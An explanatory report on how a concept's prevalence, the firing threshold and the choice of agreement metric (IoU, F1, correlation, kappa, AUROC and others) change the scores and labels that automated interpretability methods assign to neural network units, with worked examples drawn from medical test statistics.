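# How concept prevalence and metric choice distort automated feature labeling

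## How a unit gets its label and how agreement is counted

Automated feature labeling attaches a short description, such as "dog" or "color-related words", to one internal part of a neural network without a person inspecting that part. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, automate this work because there are too many parts to inspect by hand. GPT-2 XL, a small language model by today's standards, has about 300,000 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues split the activity of a single layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet into as many as 34 million features.

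Here, a unit is a part of a network that yields one number, its activation, for each input. It can be a neuron, a channel of an image network, a direction in the space of a layer's activations, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few components chosen from very many). A concept is a property that each input either has or lacks, such as containing a dog. The label is the concept or short description assigned to the unit.

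A wrong label can do harm when someone relies on it. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a chest X-ray model in which a unit bears the label "lung opacity" but really responds to markings specific to one hospital. A clinician who trusts the label will trust the diagnosis for a bad reason. Yan and colleagues also give the general form of the labeling problem, which is a search for a maximum:

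label = the concept c in C for which sim(f, c; D) is highest

Here f is the unit, C is the list of candidate concepts, D is the probe data (the inputs on which the unit and each concept are compared), and sim is the agreement metric, a formula that scores how well the unit's activity matches the concept's presence. Whoever labels the unit has to choose C, D and sim, and a different choice can produce a different label for the same unit.

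### Network Dissection, step by step

The classic example is *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which labels units in convolutional networks, the standard image recognizers of the time.

1. Choose the probe data. Bau and colleagues merged five image collections into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts that range from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes. They kept only concepts with at least ten sample images. The result is very uneven: the average color has 59,250 sample images and the average scene has 38.
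2. Record the activations. Every image goes through the network once. A convolutional unit produces a small grid of values, one for each region of the image, so each location counts as an input of its own.
3. Set a firing threshold. For each unit k, Bau and colleagues chose the level T_k such that P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005 over all locations in all images. The unit fires where its activation exceeds that level. Every unit therefore fires on the top half percent of locations, however common or rare the thing it responds to.
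4. Obtain concept annotations. Most of Broden came with objects and parts already marked pixel by pixel. Textures and scenes apply to full images, and an automatic step gave every pixel one of eleven color names. A pixel can carry several concepts at once: a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".
5. Score every candidate. The method enlarges the activation grid to the size of the image, applies the threshold, and compares the firing region with the region that the concept covers. The metric is intersection over union (IoU): the number of pixels in both regions, divided by the number in at least one of them. Both counts run over the whole dataset, except for images that have no annotation of the concept's category.
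6. Keep the best. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the label, and the unit counts as a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

That cut-off is low. If a unit's firing region and a concept's region each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels reaches it. The cut-off is presumably low partly because a coarse grid of activations cannot trace an object's outline, so even a good detector gets a modest IoU. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. That stability supports comparisons between networks, which were their main purpose, but it has little bearing on whether a given unit has the right label.

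To check the labels, human raters looked at 15 images for each unit, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer of the network AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of descriptions that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Because the raters saw only patches on which the unit activated strongly, they could catch a label that was wrong for those patches but could not notice dogs that a "dog" unit missed.

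### Descriptions written by a language model

Network Dissection can only assign labels from its list. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) removed the list in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Their pipeline uses GPT-2 XL as the subject, whose neurons need labels, and GPT-4 as both the explainer and the simulator. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe it in *Automated Interpretability*, the subject model first processes 50,000 text excerpts. The explainer then gets the 20 excerpts on which the neuron was most active, together with the activations, and writes a short description. The simulator gets the description and some text, but not the real activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token (a word or piece of a word). The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion,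 and 0 means they have no linear relation.

Bills and colleagues also used a more demanding test, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones inside the running model and measures how much the model's output changes. This test takes a lot of compute, so most of the published scores are correlations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that each neuron's score is based on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. This mixture itself affects the score. OpenAI's announcement of the work by Bills and colleagues reports descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

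*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that the scoring step has the same form in both methods. Each input gets two numbers, one for how active the unit is and one for how strongly the concept is present, and a metric compares the two across inputs. Bau and colleagues get the concept numbers from images annotated by humans and use IoU as the metric, while Bills and colleagues get them from the simulator's guesses and use correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues fit evaluations from 19 studies into this scheme. The two methods do differ in other ways. Bills and colleagues use no firing threshold, and their explainer proposes one sentence, whereas Network Dissection tries 1,197 candidates.

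More recent pipelines mostly keep the explainer and change the scorer. In "detection" scoring, a model reads whole passages and predicts which ones should activate the unit. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) has a model write one sentence from at most five top-activating samples, then computes an overlap score, F1, on held-out positive samples and random negatives.

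### The two-by-two table

Once a threshold has classified each activation as firing or silent, four counts contain all the information in the probe data about how one unit relates to one concept. Suppose there are 10,000 images, 500 of which contain a dog, and a unit fires on 400 images, 300 of which contain a dog.

| | Unit fires | Unit silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog present | 300 | 200 | 500 |
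| Dog absent | 100 | 9,400 | 9,500 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Doctors use the same table to judge diagnostic tests, counting patients instead of images. The rest of this report follows their convention, treating the concept as the disease and firing as a positive test result. The 300 images are therefore true positives, the 100 are false positives (the unit fires without a dog), the 200 are false negatives and the 9,400 are true negatives. The basic measures are all ratios of these counts.

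| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | share of inputs with the concept | 500 / 10,000 = 0.05 |
| Firing rate | share of inputs on which the unit fires | 400 / 10,000 = 0.04 |
| Sensitivity | share of inputs with the concept on which the unit fires | 300 / 500 = 0.60 |
| Specificity | share of inputs without the concept on which the unit stays silent | 9,400 / 9,500 = 0.989 |
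| Positive predictive value (PPV) | share of firing inputs that have the concept | 300 / 400 = 0.75 |
| Negative predictive value | share of silent inputs that lack the concept | 9,400 / 9,600 = 0.979 |
| IoU | true positives / (true positives + false positives + false negatives) | 300 / 600 = 0.50 |
| F1 | 2 × true positives / (inputs with the concept + firing inputs) | 600 / 900 = 0.67 |

Sensitivity is the fraction of dog images on which the unit fires, and PPV is the fraction of the unit's firings that are on dog images. Both have the same numerator, the 300 dog images on which the unit fires, but their denominators differ, so the two values can be far apart. People often confuse them, in medicine as well as in feature labeling.

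F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), F1 rises whenever IoU does, so the two metrics always rank candidate labels in the same order. The IoU cut-off of 0.04 in Network Dissection corresponds to an F1 of 0.077. Neither F1 nor IoU uses the 9,400 images with no dog and no firing. Correlation uses all four counts, and in the example it comes to 0.66 with firing and concept both coded as 0 or 1.

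### When firing is the truth

The medical convention treats the presence of the concept as ground truth and the unit as a test that may be wrong. If a label is meant to predict what the unit will do, one can equally well treat the unit's firing as ground truth and the label as a prediction that may be wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues call the first the classification framing and the second the simulation framing, and they describe the choice between them as arbitrary.

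Either the concept or the unit's firing can be treated as the truth. Switching between them leaves the counts unchanged but swaps which errors are called false positives and which are called false negatives. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real positives that the prediction finds. When the concept is the truth, precision is PPV and recall is sensitivity. When firing is the truth, these are reversed. Metrics that treat both kinds of error alike, such as F1, IoU, accuracy and correlation, are the same either way.

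| Name here | Oikarinen and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Yan and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Precision | Precision | Recall | Sensitivity |
| PPV | Recall | Recall | Precision | Specificity |

The "Recall" of Oikarinen and colleagues is thus PPV, and their "Precision" is sensitivity. Yan and colleagues, the same three researchers writing in the same year, use "Recall" for sensitivity and "Precision" for PPV. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" to mean that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, which is PPV, whereas specificity in the medical sense concerns inputs where the concept is absent. AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, is also ambiguous. Oikarinen and colleagues treat firing as the ground truth in their "AUC", and their "Inverse AUC" is what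 Yan and colleagues call AUROC.

Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the descriptions by Bills and colleagues that had scored 0.8 or more, and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. This means that the units fired on 64% of the test inputs that matched their descriptions, and that half of the test inputs on which they fired matched. The more serious fault of these descriptions was that they left out much of what the units responded to. A reader who skips the translation and reads the recall in the usual way would wrongly conclude that the units missed half of the matching inputs. The F1 of 0.56 is the same under both readings. All three figures come from sentences that Huang and colleagues assembled for the test, so they do not give the rates in ordinary text.

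### What a single label hides

A published label is usually one word or one sentence, sometimes with a score, and leaves out the runners-up. Bau and colleagues note that one unit may pass the cut-off for several concepts, and that they report only the top one. A concept outside the list can never be chosen, however well it fits. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeat the warning that results depend on the vocabulary in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer version of the same work. Some labels show how loosely a "best" concept can fit. For one AlexNet unit, human annotators wrote "windows" where the method chose the texture "chequered", and for another, "horizontal lines" where it chose "crosswalk".

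A unit's label depends on the metric as well as the list of candidate concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example with six images (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo) and a unit that fires on the first three, the pets. If "pet" is a candidate, it gets a perfect score on every metric. If "pet" is removed, the best label for the same unit depends on the metric. "Animal" scores highest on PPV, since everything the unit fires on is an animal. "Dog" scores highest on IoU, at 0.67 against 0.50 for "animal". "Dog" and "cat" tie on sensitivity, because the unit fires on every example of both.

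The firing threshold can change the label even when the list and the metric are fixed. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 images contain an animal, including the 500 with dogs. The table above uses a strict threshold. A looser one makes the unit fire on 1,000 images.

| Candidate | Strict threshold (400 firings) | Loose threshold (1,000 firings) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog (500 images) | 300 shared, IoU 0.50 | 450 shared, IoU 0.43 |
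| Animal (1,500 images) | 380 shared, IoU 0.25 | 900 shared, IoU 0.56 |

Changing the threshold can change the label from "dog" to "animal", and readers can't tell from the published label which threshold produced it. Counting pixels instead of images has a similar effect. If a dog fills a fifth of each image it appears in, a base rate of 5% by image becomes 1% by pixel, which changes every ratio that involves the base rate.

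Language-model pipelines have fewer visible settings, but their hidden settings affect scores no less. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored sparse autoencoder features in two language models while varying one choice at a time: the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder, even though such scores are often used to compare designs. For simulation scoring on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. Rewording the description changed simulation and detection scores little.

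Some of the change in scores between corpora may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code ought to score differently on Wikipedia, but this doesn't explain changes between samples from the same corpus. The study covers one layer in each model and a single scoring model, so the exact percentages will not carry over to other set-ups. It also measures the stability of scores, and the descriptions stayed similar in meaning while the scores changed. Two research groups could therefore publish similar descriptions of a feature, one with a high score and one with a low score, because they had drawn different examples.

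## How the base rate of a concept moves each agreement score

The simplest difference between two sets of probe data is the base rate of the concept, which depends on how someone put the data together. A test set with equal numbers of dog and non-dog images has a base rate of 50% for "dog", while a random sample of photographs might have one of 1%.

We can isolate the base rate's effect on a score by holding one unit's behavior fixed. Our example unit fires on 80% of the inputs that contain its concept (sensitivity 0.80) and stays inactive on 99% of the inputs that don't (specificity 0.99).

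### One unit at three base rates

In 100,000 inputs, this unit produces the following counts.

| Base rate | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 49,500 |
| 1% | 800 | 200 | 990 | 98,010 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 999 | 98,901 |

From the top row to the bottom row, true positives fall by a factor of 500 while false positives double. Any score that compares the two therefore changes, even though the unit is the same.

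Write p for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. As shares of all inputs, the four counts are:

- true positives: Se × p
- false negatives: (1 − Se) × p
- false positives: (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)
- true negatives: Sp × (1 − p)

The firing rate, q, is the share of true positives plus the share of false positives: q = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p). Substituting these shares into each score's definition gives the score as a function of the base rate.

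| Score | Formula | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | Se × p / q | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Negative predictive value | Sp × (1 − p) / (1 − q) | 0.83 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |
| Accuracy | Se × p + Sp × (1 − p) | 0.895 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| F1 | 2 × Se × p / (p + q) | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| IoU | Se × p / (p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)) | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Matthews correlation | (Se + Sp − 1) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))] | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
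| Lift | Se / q | 2.0 | 45 | 74 |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the unit fires and the concept is present, or the unit doesn't fire and the concept is absent. Lift is PPV divided by the base rate, so it measures how much more common the concept is among inputs that make the unit fire than among all inputs. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables. Its numerator is (true positives × true negatives) − (false positives × false negatives), which simplifies to p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1) when each count is expressed as a share of all inputs. Dividing by the two standard deviations, √[p(1 − p)] and √[q(1 − q)], gives the formula in the table.

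The same unit can have an IoU of 0.79 or 0.07. A reader who saw only these numbers would probably conclude that they came from an excellent detector and a nearly useless one.

### How each score responds

**PPV.** *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives the formulas for PPV and negative predictive value and illustrates them with a blood measure for prostate cancer. At the chosen cut-off, the measure had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%. Clinically significant cancer was present in 26% of the men who tested positive and 23% of all the men in the study, so a positive result gave a patient very little information despite the high sensitivity.

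*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites breast cancer screening as the standard example of the confusion between sensitivity and PPV. The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the base rate is 1%. Only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer, yet even physicians mistake the sensitivity for this probability. The fixed unit has the same sensitivity, but its PPV at a 1% base rate is 45% because its specificity is 99%. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of the false positives, which make up most of the firings for a rare concept.

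**IoU and F1.** IoU has a simple form if the base rate is written as odds, o = p / (1 − p):

IoU = Se × o / (o + (1 − Sp))

When the concept is common, its odds, o, are much larger than the false positive rate, 1 − Sp, and IoU is close to the sensitivity. When the odds equal the false positive rate, IoU is exactly half the sensitivity. Below that point, IoU falls almost in proportion to the base rate. The fixed unit has a false positive rate of 1%, so it scores 0.40 at a base rate of 1%. If its false positive rate were 0.1%, it would not drop to 0.40 until the base rate reached 0.1%. Whether a concept is rare enough to lower IoU substantially therefore depends on how often the unit fires when the concept is absent.

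The fixed unit's IoU would fall below Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04 at a base rate of about 1 in 1,900. The dog unit from the earlier example has an IoU of 0.50 at a base rate of 5%. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its IoU would be 0.59 in a balanced sample and 0.29 at a base rate of 1%.

**Accuracy.** The fixed unit's accuracy is 0.99 − 0.19p, so it rises as the concept gets rarer, because more inputs then lack the concept and the unit does better on those. But a dead unit, one that never fires, has an accuracy of 1 − p. At a base rate of 1%, the dead unit scores 0.99 and the fixed unit 0.988. At 0.1%, they score 0.999 and 0.990. The dead unit has higher accuracy whenever the fixed unit has more false positives than true positives, which here means at any base rate below 1 in 81. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose labels or units for rare concepts.

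**Correlation.** As a concept gets rarer, the Matthews correlation falls more slowly than IoU. For very rare concepts it shrinks with the square root of the base rate, so making a concept 100 times rarer divides the correlation by about 10 and IoU by about 100. Unlike IoU, the correlation also falls when the concept is very common. For the fixed unit it peaks at 0.85 near a base rate of 20% and drops to 0.53 at 90%, where IoU is still 0.80. The square of the correlation equals (Se + Sp − 1) × (PPV + negative predictive value − 1), so it falls if either predictive value is low. The negative predictive value is low when nearly every input has the concept, because many of the inputs on which the unit is silent then have it too.

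Using raw activations instead of a firing threshold doesn't remove the effect. Suppose activations have the same spread with and without the concept, and the two averages lie d standard deviations apart. The correlation between activation and concept is then

r = d√[p(1 − p)] / √[1 + d²p(1 − p)]

With d = 3, a wide separation, the correlation r falls from 0.83 at a base rate of 50% to 0.29 at 1% and 0.09 at 0.1%. Some pipelines score descriptions by correlation, as Bills and colleagues did with GPT-2's neurons. On a random sample of text, a description of something rare can get a low score this way even if the neuron separates that thing cleanly from everything else.

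### Scores that stay constant

Some scores use only sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is a share of the inputs with the concept, and specificity is a share of the inputs without it, so changing the concept's base rate doesn't affect these scores.

| Score | Formula | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | (Se + Sp) / 2 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Youden's index | Se + Sp − 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
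| Positive likelihood ratio | Se / (1 − Sp) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | (1 − Se) / Sp | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AUROC, concept as truth | (Se + Sp) / 2 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| AUROC, firing as truth | (PPV + negative predictive value) / 2 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| AUPRC, concept as truth | Se × PPV + (1 − Se) × p | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Chance level of that AUPRC | p | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

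The positive likelihood ratio is the rate at which the unit fires on inputs with the concept, divided by the rate at which it fires on inputs without it. It is also the quickest way to calculate PPV, because multiplying the base-rate odds by the ratio gives the odds that a firing input has the concept. At a base rate of 1%, a ratio of 80 raises the odds from 1:99 to 80:99, which is a PPV of 45%.

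AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate because it compares one random input that has the concept with one that lacks it, however many of each the data contain. The formula in the table is for a unit that either fires or doesn't, and it counts ties as half. Graded activations would give a different value, but it would still be independent of the base rate.

AUROC is unaffected by the base rate only if the concept is treated as the truth. If firing is the truth, as in the "AUC" of Oikarinen and colleagues, the score compares a random input that makes the unit fire with a random one that doesn't. The mix of inputs in those two groups depends on the base rate. For the fixed unit, this version of AUROC falls from 0.91 to 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Two papers could therefore report an "AUC" for the same unit and concept, with only one of the values stable across datasets.

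AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, changes with the base rate because precision does. Its chance level is about equal to the base rate, p. If a score is pure noise, the inputs above any threshold are a random selection, and on average a share p of them has the concept. Precision is then about p at every level of recall, so the area under the curve is also about p. An AUPRC of 0.36 would be worse than guessing in a balanced sample, but at a base rate of 1% it is 36 times the chance level. Researchers disagree about whether AUROC or AUPRC is better for rare concepts, but an AUPRC is hard to interpret without the base rate.

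A score that stays constant as prevalence changes makes datasets comparable, but it doesn't show how many false positives someone using the unit would see for each true positive. For example, Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012), in *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, compared two blood tests for latent tuberculosis. QuantiFERON, which is very similar to the fixed unit, has a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99%. T-SPOT has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. In the United States, where 4.7% of people had the latent infection, switching from QuantiFERON to T-SPOT would add about 38 false positives for each additional true positive. In the Ivory Coast, where 54.6% had it, the switch would add 1.5.

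Youden's index is 0.80 for QuantiFERON and 0.74 for T-SPOT in both countries, so it doesn't reflect this difference. Lowering a unit's firing threshold likewise raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. If the concept is rare, a small drop in specificity can cause most of the unit's firings to be on unrelated inputs, while balanced accuracy hardly changes.

### The kappa paradox

Medical statisticians argued about a closely related problem decades ago, when they wanted to measure agreement between two raters, such as two doctors reading the same scans. Their standard measure, Cohen's kappa, starts from the observed agreement Po, the share of cases on which both raters give the same answer. It then corrects for Pe, the agreement one would expect if each rater gave the same number of "yes" answers as before but distributed them at random:

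kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Feinstein and Cicchetti pointed out in 1990 that kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) works through the best-known pair of tables, each with 100 cases.

| | Balanced table | Lopsided table |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say yes | 40 | 80 |
| Only rater A says yes | 9 | 10 |
| Only rater B says yes | 6 | 5 |
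| Both raters say no | 45 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The raters agree on 85 cases in both tables. But in the lopsided table, both say "yes" so often that random answers at the same rates would agree 78% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement over chance. In a more extreme table with 90 joint "yes" answers, no joint "no" answers and 10 disagreements, observed agreement is 0.90 but kappa is −0.05.

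Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second oddity, which is that kappa can be higher when the raters differ more in how often they say "yes". Observed agreement is 0.60 in both of Shankar and Bangdiwala's example tables, but kappa is 0.13 when the raters say "yes" 60 and 70 times and 0.26 when they say it 60 and 30 times.

If a unit and a concept annotation are treated as the two raters, observed agreement is accuracy. The fixed unit's kappa is 0.79 at a base rate of 50%, 0.57 at 1% and 0.13 at 0.1%. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa against prevalence for several levels of sensitivity and specificity and finds the paradox in every case once prevalence exceeds 60%. For feature labels, the problem occurs mostly at low prevalence, since most concepts are absent from most inputs.

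Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed a repair in 1993, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. It replaces the two agreement counts with their average and the two disagreement counts with theirs. The lopsided table becomes 42.5, 7.5, 7.5 and 42.5. Chance agreement is then always 0.5, and the formula reduces to

PABAK = 2 × Po − 1

Both tables now score 0.70. Reporting a bias index and a prevalence index next to kappa has also been suggested. The bias index is the difference between the two disagreement counts, divided by the number of cases, and the prevalence index is the same calculation for the two agreement counts. The prevalence index is −0.05 for the balanced table and 0.75 for the lopsided one, so readers can see that the lopsided table's kappa may be low because of prevalence.

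PABAK is observed agreement on a different scale, so it ranks units exactly as accuracy does and has the same weakness. At a base rate of 0.1%, the dead unit has a PABAK of 0.998, higher than the fixed unit's 0.98.

The same thing can happen with real data. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* compares preventive-care reminders from a cloud-based source and a local one. For one reminder about heart patients, kappa was 0.10 and PABAK was 0.85. The published indices imply that both sources issued this reminder in roughly 1 case in 100, and only one did in 7 or 8. The PABAK of 0.85 would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether the sources agree on who should get the reminder.

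Other proposed replacements have the same problem. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, partly because it stays close to observed agreement when most cases fall into one category, and they find that Gwet's AC1 index behaves similarly. In the lopsided table, the B-statistic is 0.82 and AC1 is 0.81. For a rare concept, however, staying close to observed agreement is a drawback. At a base rate of 0.1%, both measures give the dead unit a higher score (0.999) than the fixed one (0.99). They may suit a comparison of two doctors whose "yes" and "no" answers matter equally, but they are poor measures of whether a unit detects a rare concept.

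Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement on "yes" and agreement on "no" separately. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* defines positive agreement as twice the joint "yes" count, divided by that doubled count plus all disagreements, which is the same as F1. Negative agreement uses the joint "no" count instead. In the lopsided table, positive agreement is 0.91 and negative agreement is 0.40. The low kappa looks much less paradoxical given that the raters agreed on only 5 of the 20 cases where at least one of them said "no". In a similar example from the ophthalmology paper, examiners sorted cases into "breeding yes" and "breeding no", with 94% agreement on "yes" and 22% on "no".

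Averaging over many categories can hide the problem. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* introduces a kappa that adds up contributions from several categories. It warns that the paradox may be hidden in one category's contribution and advises checking each category separately. An average agreement score over a thousand concepts needs the same check, because scores for rare concepts may behave quite differently from scores for common ones.

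### Recommendations from medical image analysis

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Methods* in 2024) gives the most systematic advice on choosing a metric, and it comes from a field where a bad choice can affect patients. A consortium of 73 experts developed the recommendations through repeated surveys and workshops, and more than 75% of the voters had to approve each component. Users describe their problem in a standard form, called a fingerprint, and then follow a decision tree to a metric.

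Two of the questions in the fingerprint concern base rates. One is whether the base rates in the test data match those in the population of interest. The other is whether the user wants to compensate for one class being much more common than the other. When all errors are equally serious, the answers lead to these choices:

| Situation | Recommended score |
|---|---|
| Base rates match the population, no compensation wanted | Accuracy |
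| Base rates match the population, compensation wanted | Balanced accuracy, Matthews correlation or normalized expected cost |
| Base rates do not match the population | Balanced accuracy or expected cost |

Expected cost is the least familiar of these. For two classes it is

expected cost = p × (1 − Se) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × (cost of a false alarm)

Normalized expected cost divides the expected cost by the cost of always giving the best single answer, so a value of 1 means no improvement over that answer. To calculate either for a target population, the user can set p to that population's base rate instead of the test data's. The same substitution works for every formula in the tables above. For example, someone who has measured sensitivity and specificity on a balanced sample can calculate the PPV or IoU to expect at a base rate of 0.1%, provided sensitivity and specificity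 stay the same.

Maier-Hein and colleagues show how accuracy can mislead, using a classifier that misses the only positive among 10,002 cases and raises one false alarm, yet has an accuracy above 0.999. They also compare the scores of an algorithm with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 on two datasets. When the base rate goes from 50% to 90%, accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.89, the Matthews correlation falls from 0.70 to 0.56, and balanced accuracy stays at 0.85.

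The consortium doesn't always treat independence from the base rate as a virtue. In one of its examples, a system finds 100 of 101 positives among about 10,200 cases but also raises 100 false alarms. Balanced accuracy is a nearly perfect 0.99, even though half the alarms are false. Normalized expected cost is 1, the same as for a system that always answers "no", because both make 101 errors. The consortium considers the Matthews correlation of 0.70 closest to a sensible verdict, which is that the system is quite good but not perfect. Among scores that don't depend on a threshold, it recommends AUROC by default and suggests average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, when the rare class is the one that matters.

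For images scored pixel by pixel, the consortium advises against pooling all the pixels in a dataset, because pixels from the same image are highly correlated. It recommends scoring each image and then averaging. Network Dissection pools the pixels, so a few images in which the concept fills most of the frame can dominate a label's IoU. However, if a per-image average covers only images that contain the concept, it leaves out every image where the unit fires but the concept is absent.

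This advice rests on expert agreement and worked examples. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no known way to measure whether one set of metrics is better than another. They also wrote for people testing a classifier whose target is known in advance, whereas someone labeling a feature has to find the target. Still, their question about the population of interest applies to feature labeling. If someone plans to use a "dog" unit to flag dog images in ordinary traffic, the base rate in that traffic determines how many flags will be wrong. If they want to compare how selective a unit is across two datasets, a score that changes with the base rate will distort the comparison.

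The consortium planned regular updates, but the 2024 recommendations still appear to be current. Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025) cite that version in their editorial, *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*.

*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) automates the rules by including them in the instructions for a system that selects metrics for medical image classifiers. When classes are imbalanced and the user wants to compensate for this, the instructions list balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation as alternatives. At a base rate of 0.1%, the fixed unit scores 0.895 on balanced accuracy and 0.24 on the Matthews correlation, so an auditor needs to know which metric the system picked and why.

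### When sensitivity and specificity change too

All these calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes. Monaghan and colleagues treat this as a reasonable working assumption but note that both can vary with prevalence. Bentley and colleagues make the same assumption for their tuberculosis tests and call it somewhat artificial. Data with a different base rate usually come from a different source, where the dogs may be easier or harder to detect.

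The formulas are still exact for any one dataset, as long as Se and Sp are the values in that dataset. Using values from one dataset to predict scores in another is uncertain.

Network Dissection sets each unit's threshold so that the unit fires on 0.5% of locations in whatever probe data it uses, whereas a medical laboratory usually keeps its cut-off when it tests a new group of patients. If a concept covers 5% of locations, the unit can fire on at most a tenth of the concept's locations, so its sensitivity and IoU can't exceed 0.10, however well its activations separate the concept from everything else. Adding more examples of the concept to the probe data can lower the unit's sensitivity, because the threshold rises to keep the firing rate at 0.5%.

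## How the base rate decides which label wins

When a score changes with the base rate, the base rate can decide which label wins, because a unit's candidate labels have different base rates in the same probe data. The effect would do little harm if it changed every candidate's score equally.

A hypothetical unit fires on 90% of dog images, 90% of cat images and 1% of everything else. "Pet" would suit it but isn't among the candidate labels. The probe data consist of 1,000 images: 100 dogs, 20 cats and 880 others. The unit fires on 90 dogs, 18 cats and, on average, 8.8 others, for a total of 116.8 firings.

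- IoU for "dog": 90 / (100 + 116.8 − 90) = 0.71
- IoU for "cat": 18 / (20 + 116.8 − 18) = 0.15

"Dog" wins easily. With 20 dogs and 100 cats, the two scores trade places and the same unit gets the label "cat". Other metrics treat the original data differently:

| Score | Dog | Cat | Pet, if it were a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| PPV | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| IoU | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
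| F1 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Lift | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| AUROC, concept as truth | 0.935 | 0.900 | 0.945 |

If a unit responds equally to two separate concepts, the more common one always has the higher IoU, however small the difference in frequency. With 61 dogs and 59 cats, the scores are 0.45 and 0.43, so a difference of two images decides the label. A large difference in base rates can outweigh a real preference for the rarer concept. If the unit fires on every cat but on only 60% of dogs, and there are 100 dogs and 20 cats, "dog" wins on IoU by 0.47 to 0.23, while "cat" scores higher on both lift and AUROC.

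Lift equals sensitivity divided by the unit's firing rate, which is the same for every candidate label. Lift therefore ranks a unit's labels exactly as sensitivity does, which is why it gives a tie in the table.

AUROC is slightly higher for "dog" than for "cat". It doesn't depend on the number of positives, but it does depend on what the negatives contain. The negatives for "cat" include 100 dogs, most of which make the unit fire, while the negatives for "dog" include only 20 cats. Swapping the counts therefore flips the AUROC label too, though the gap is only 0.035.

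### The ceiling on IoU

The overlap between concept and firing can't be larger than the smaller of the base rate p and the firing rate q, and their union can't be smaller than the larger. So

IoU ≤ min(p, q) / max(p, q)

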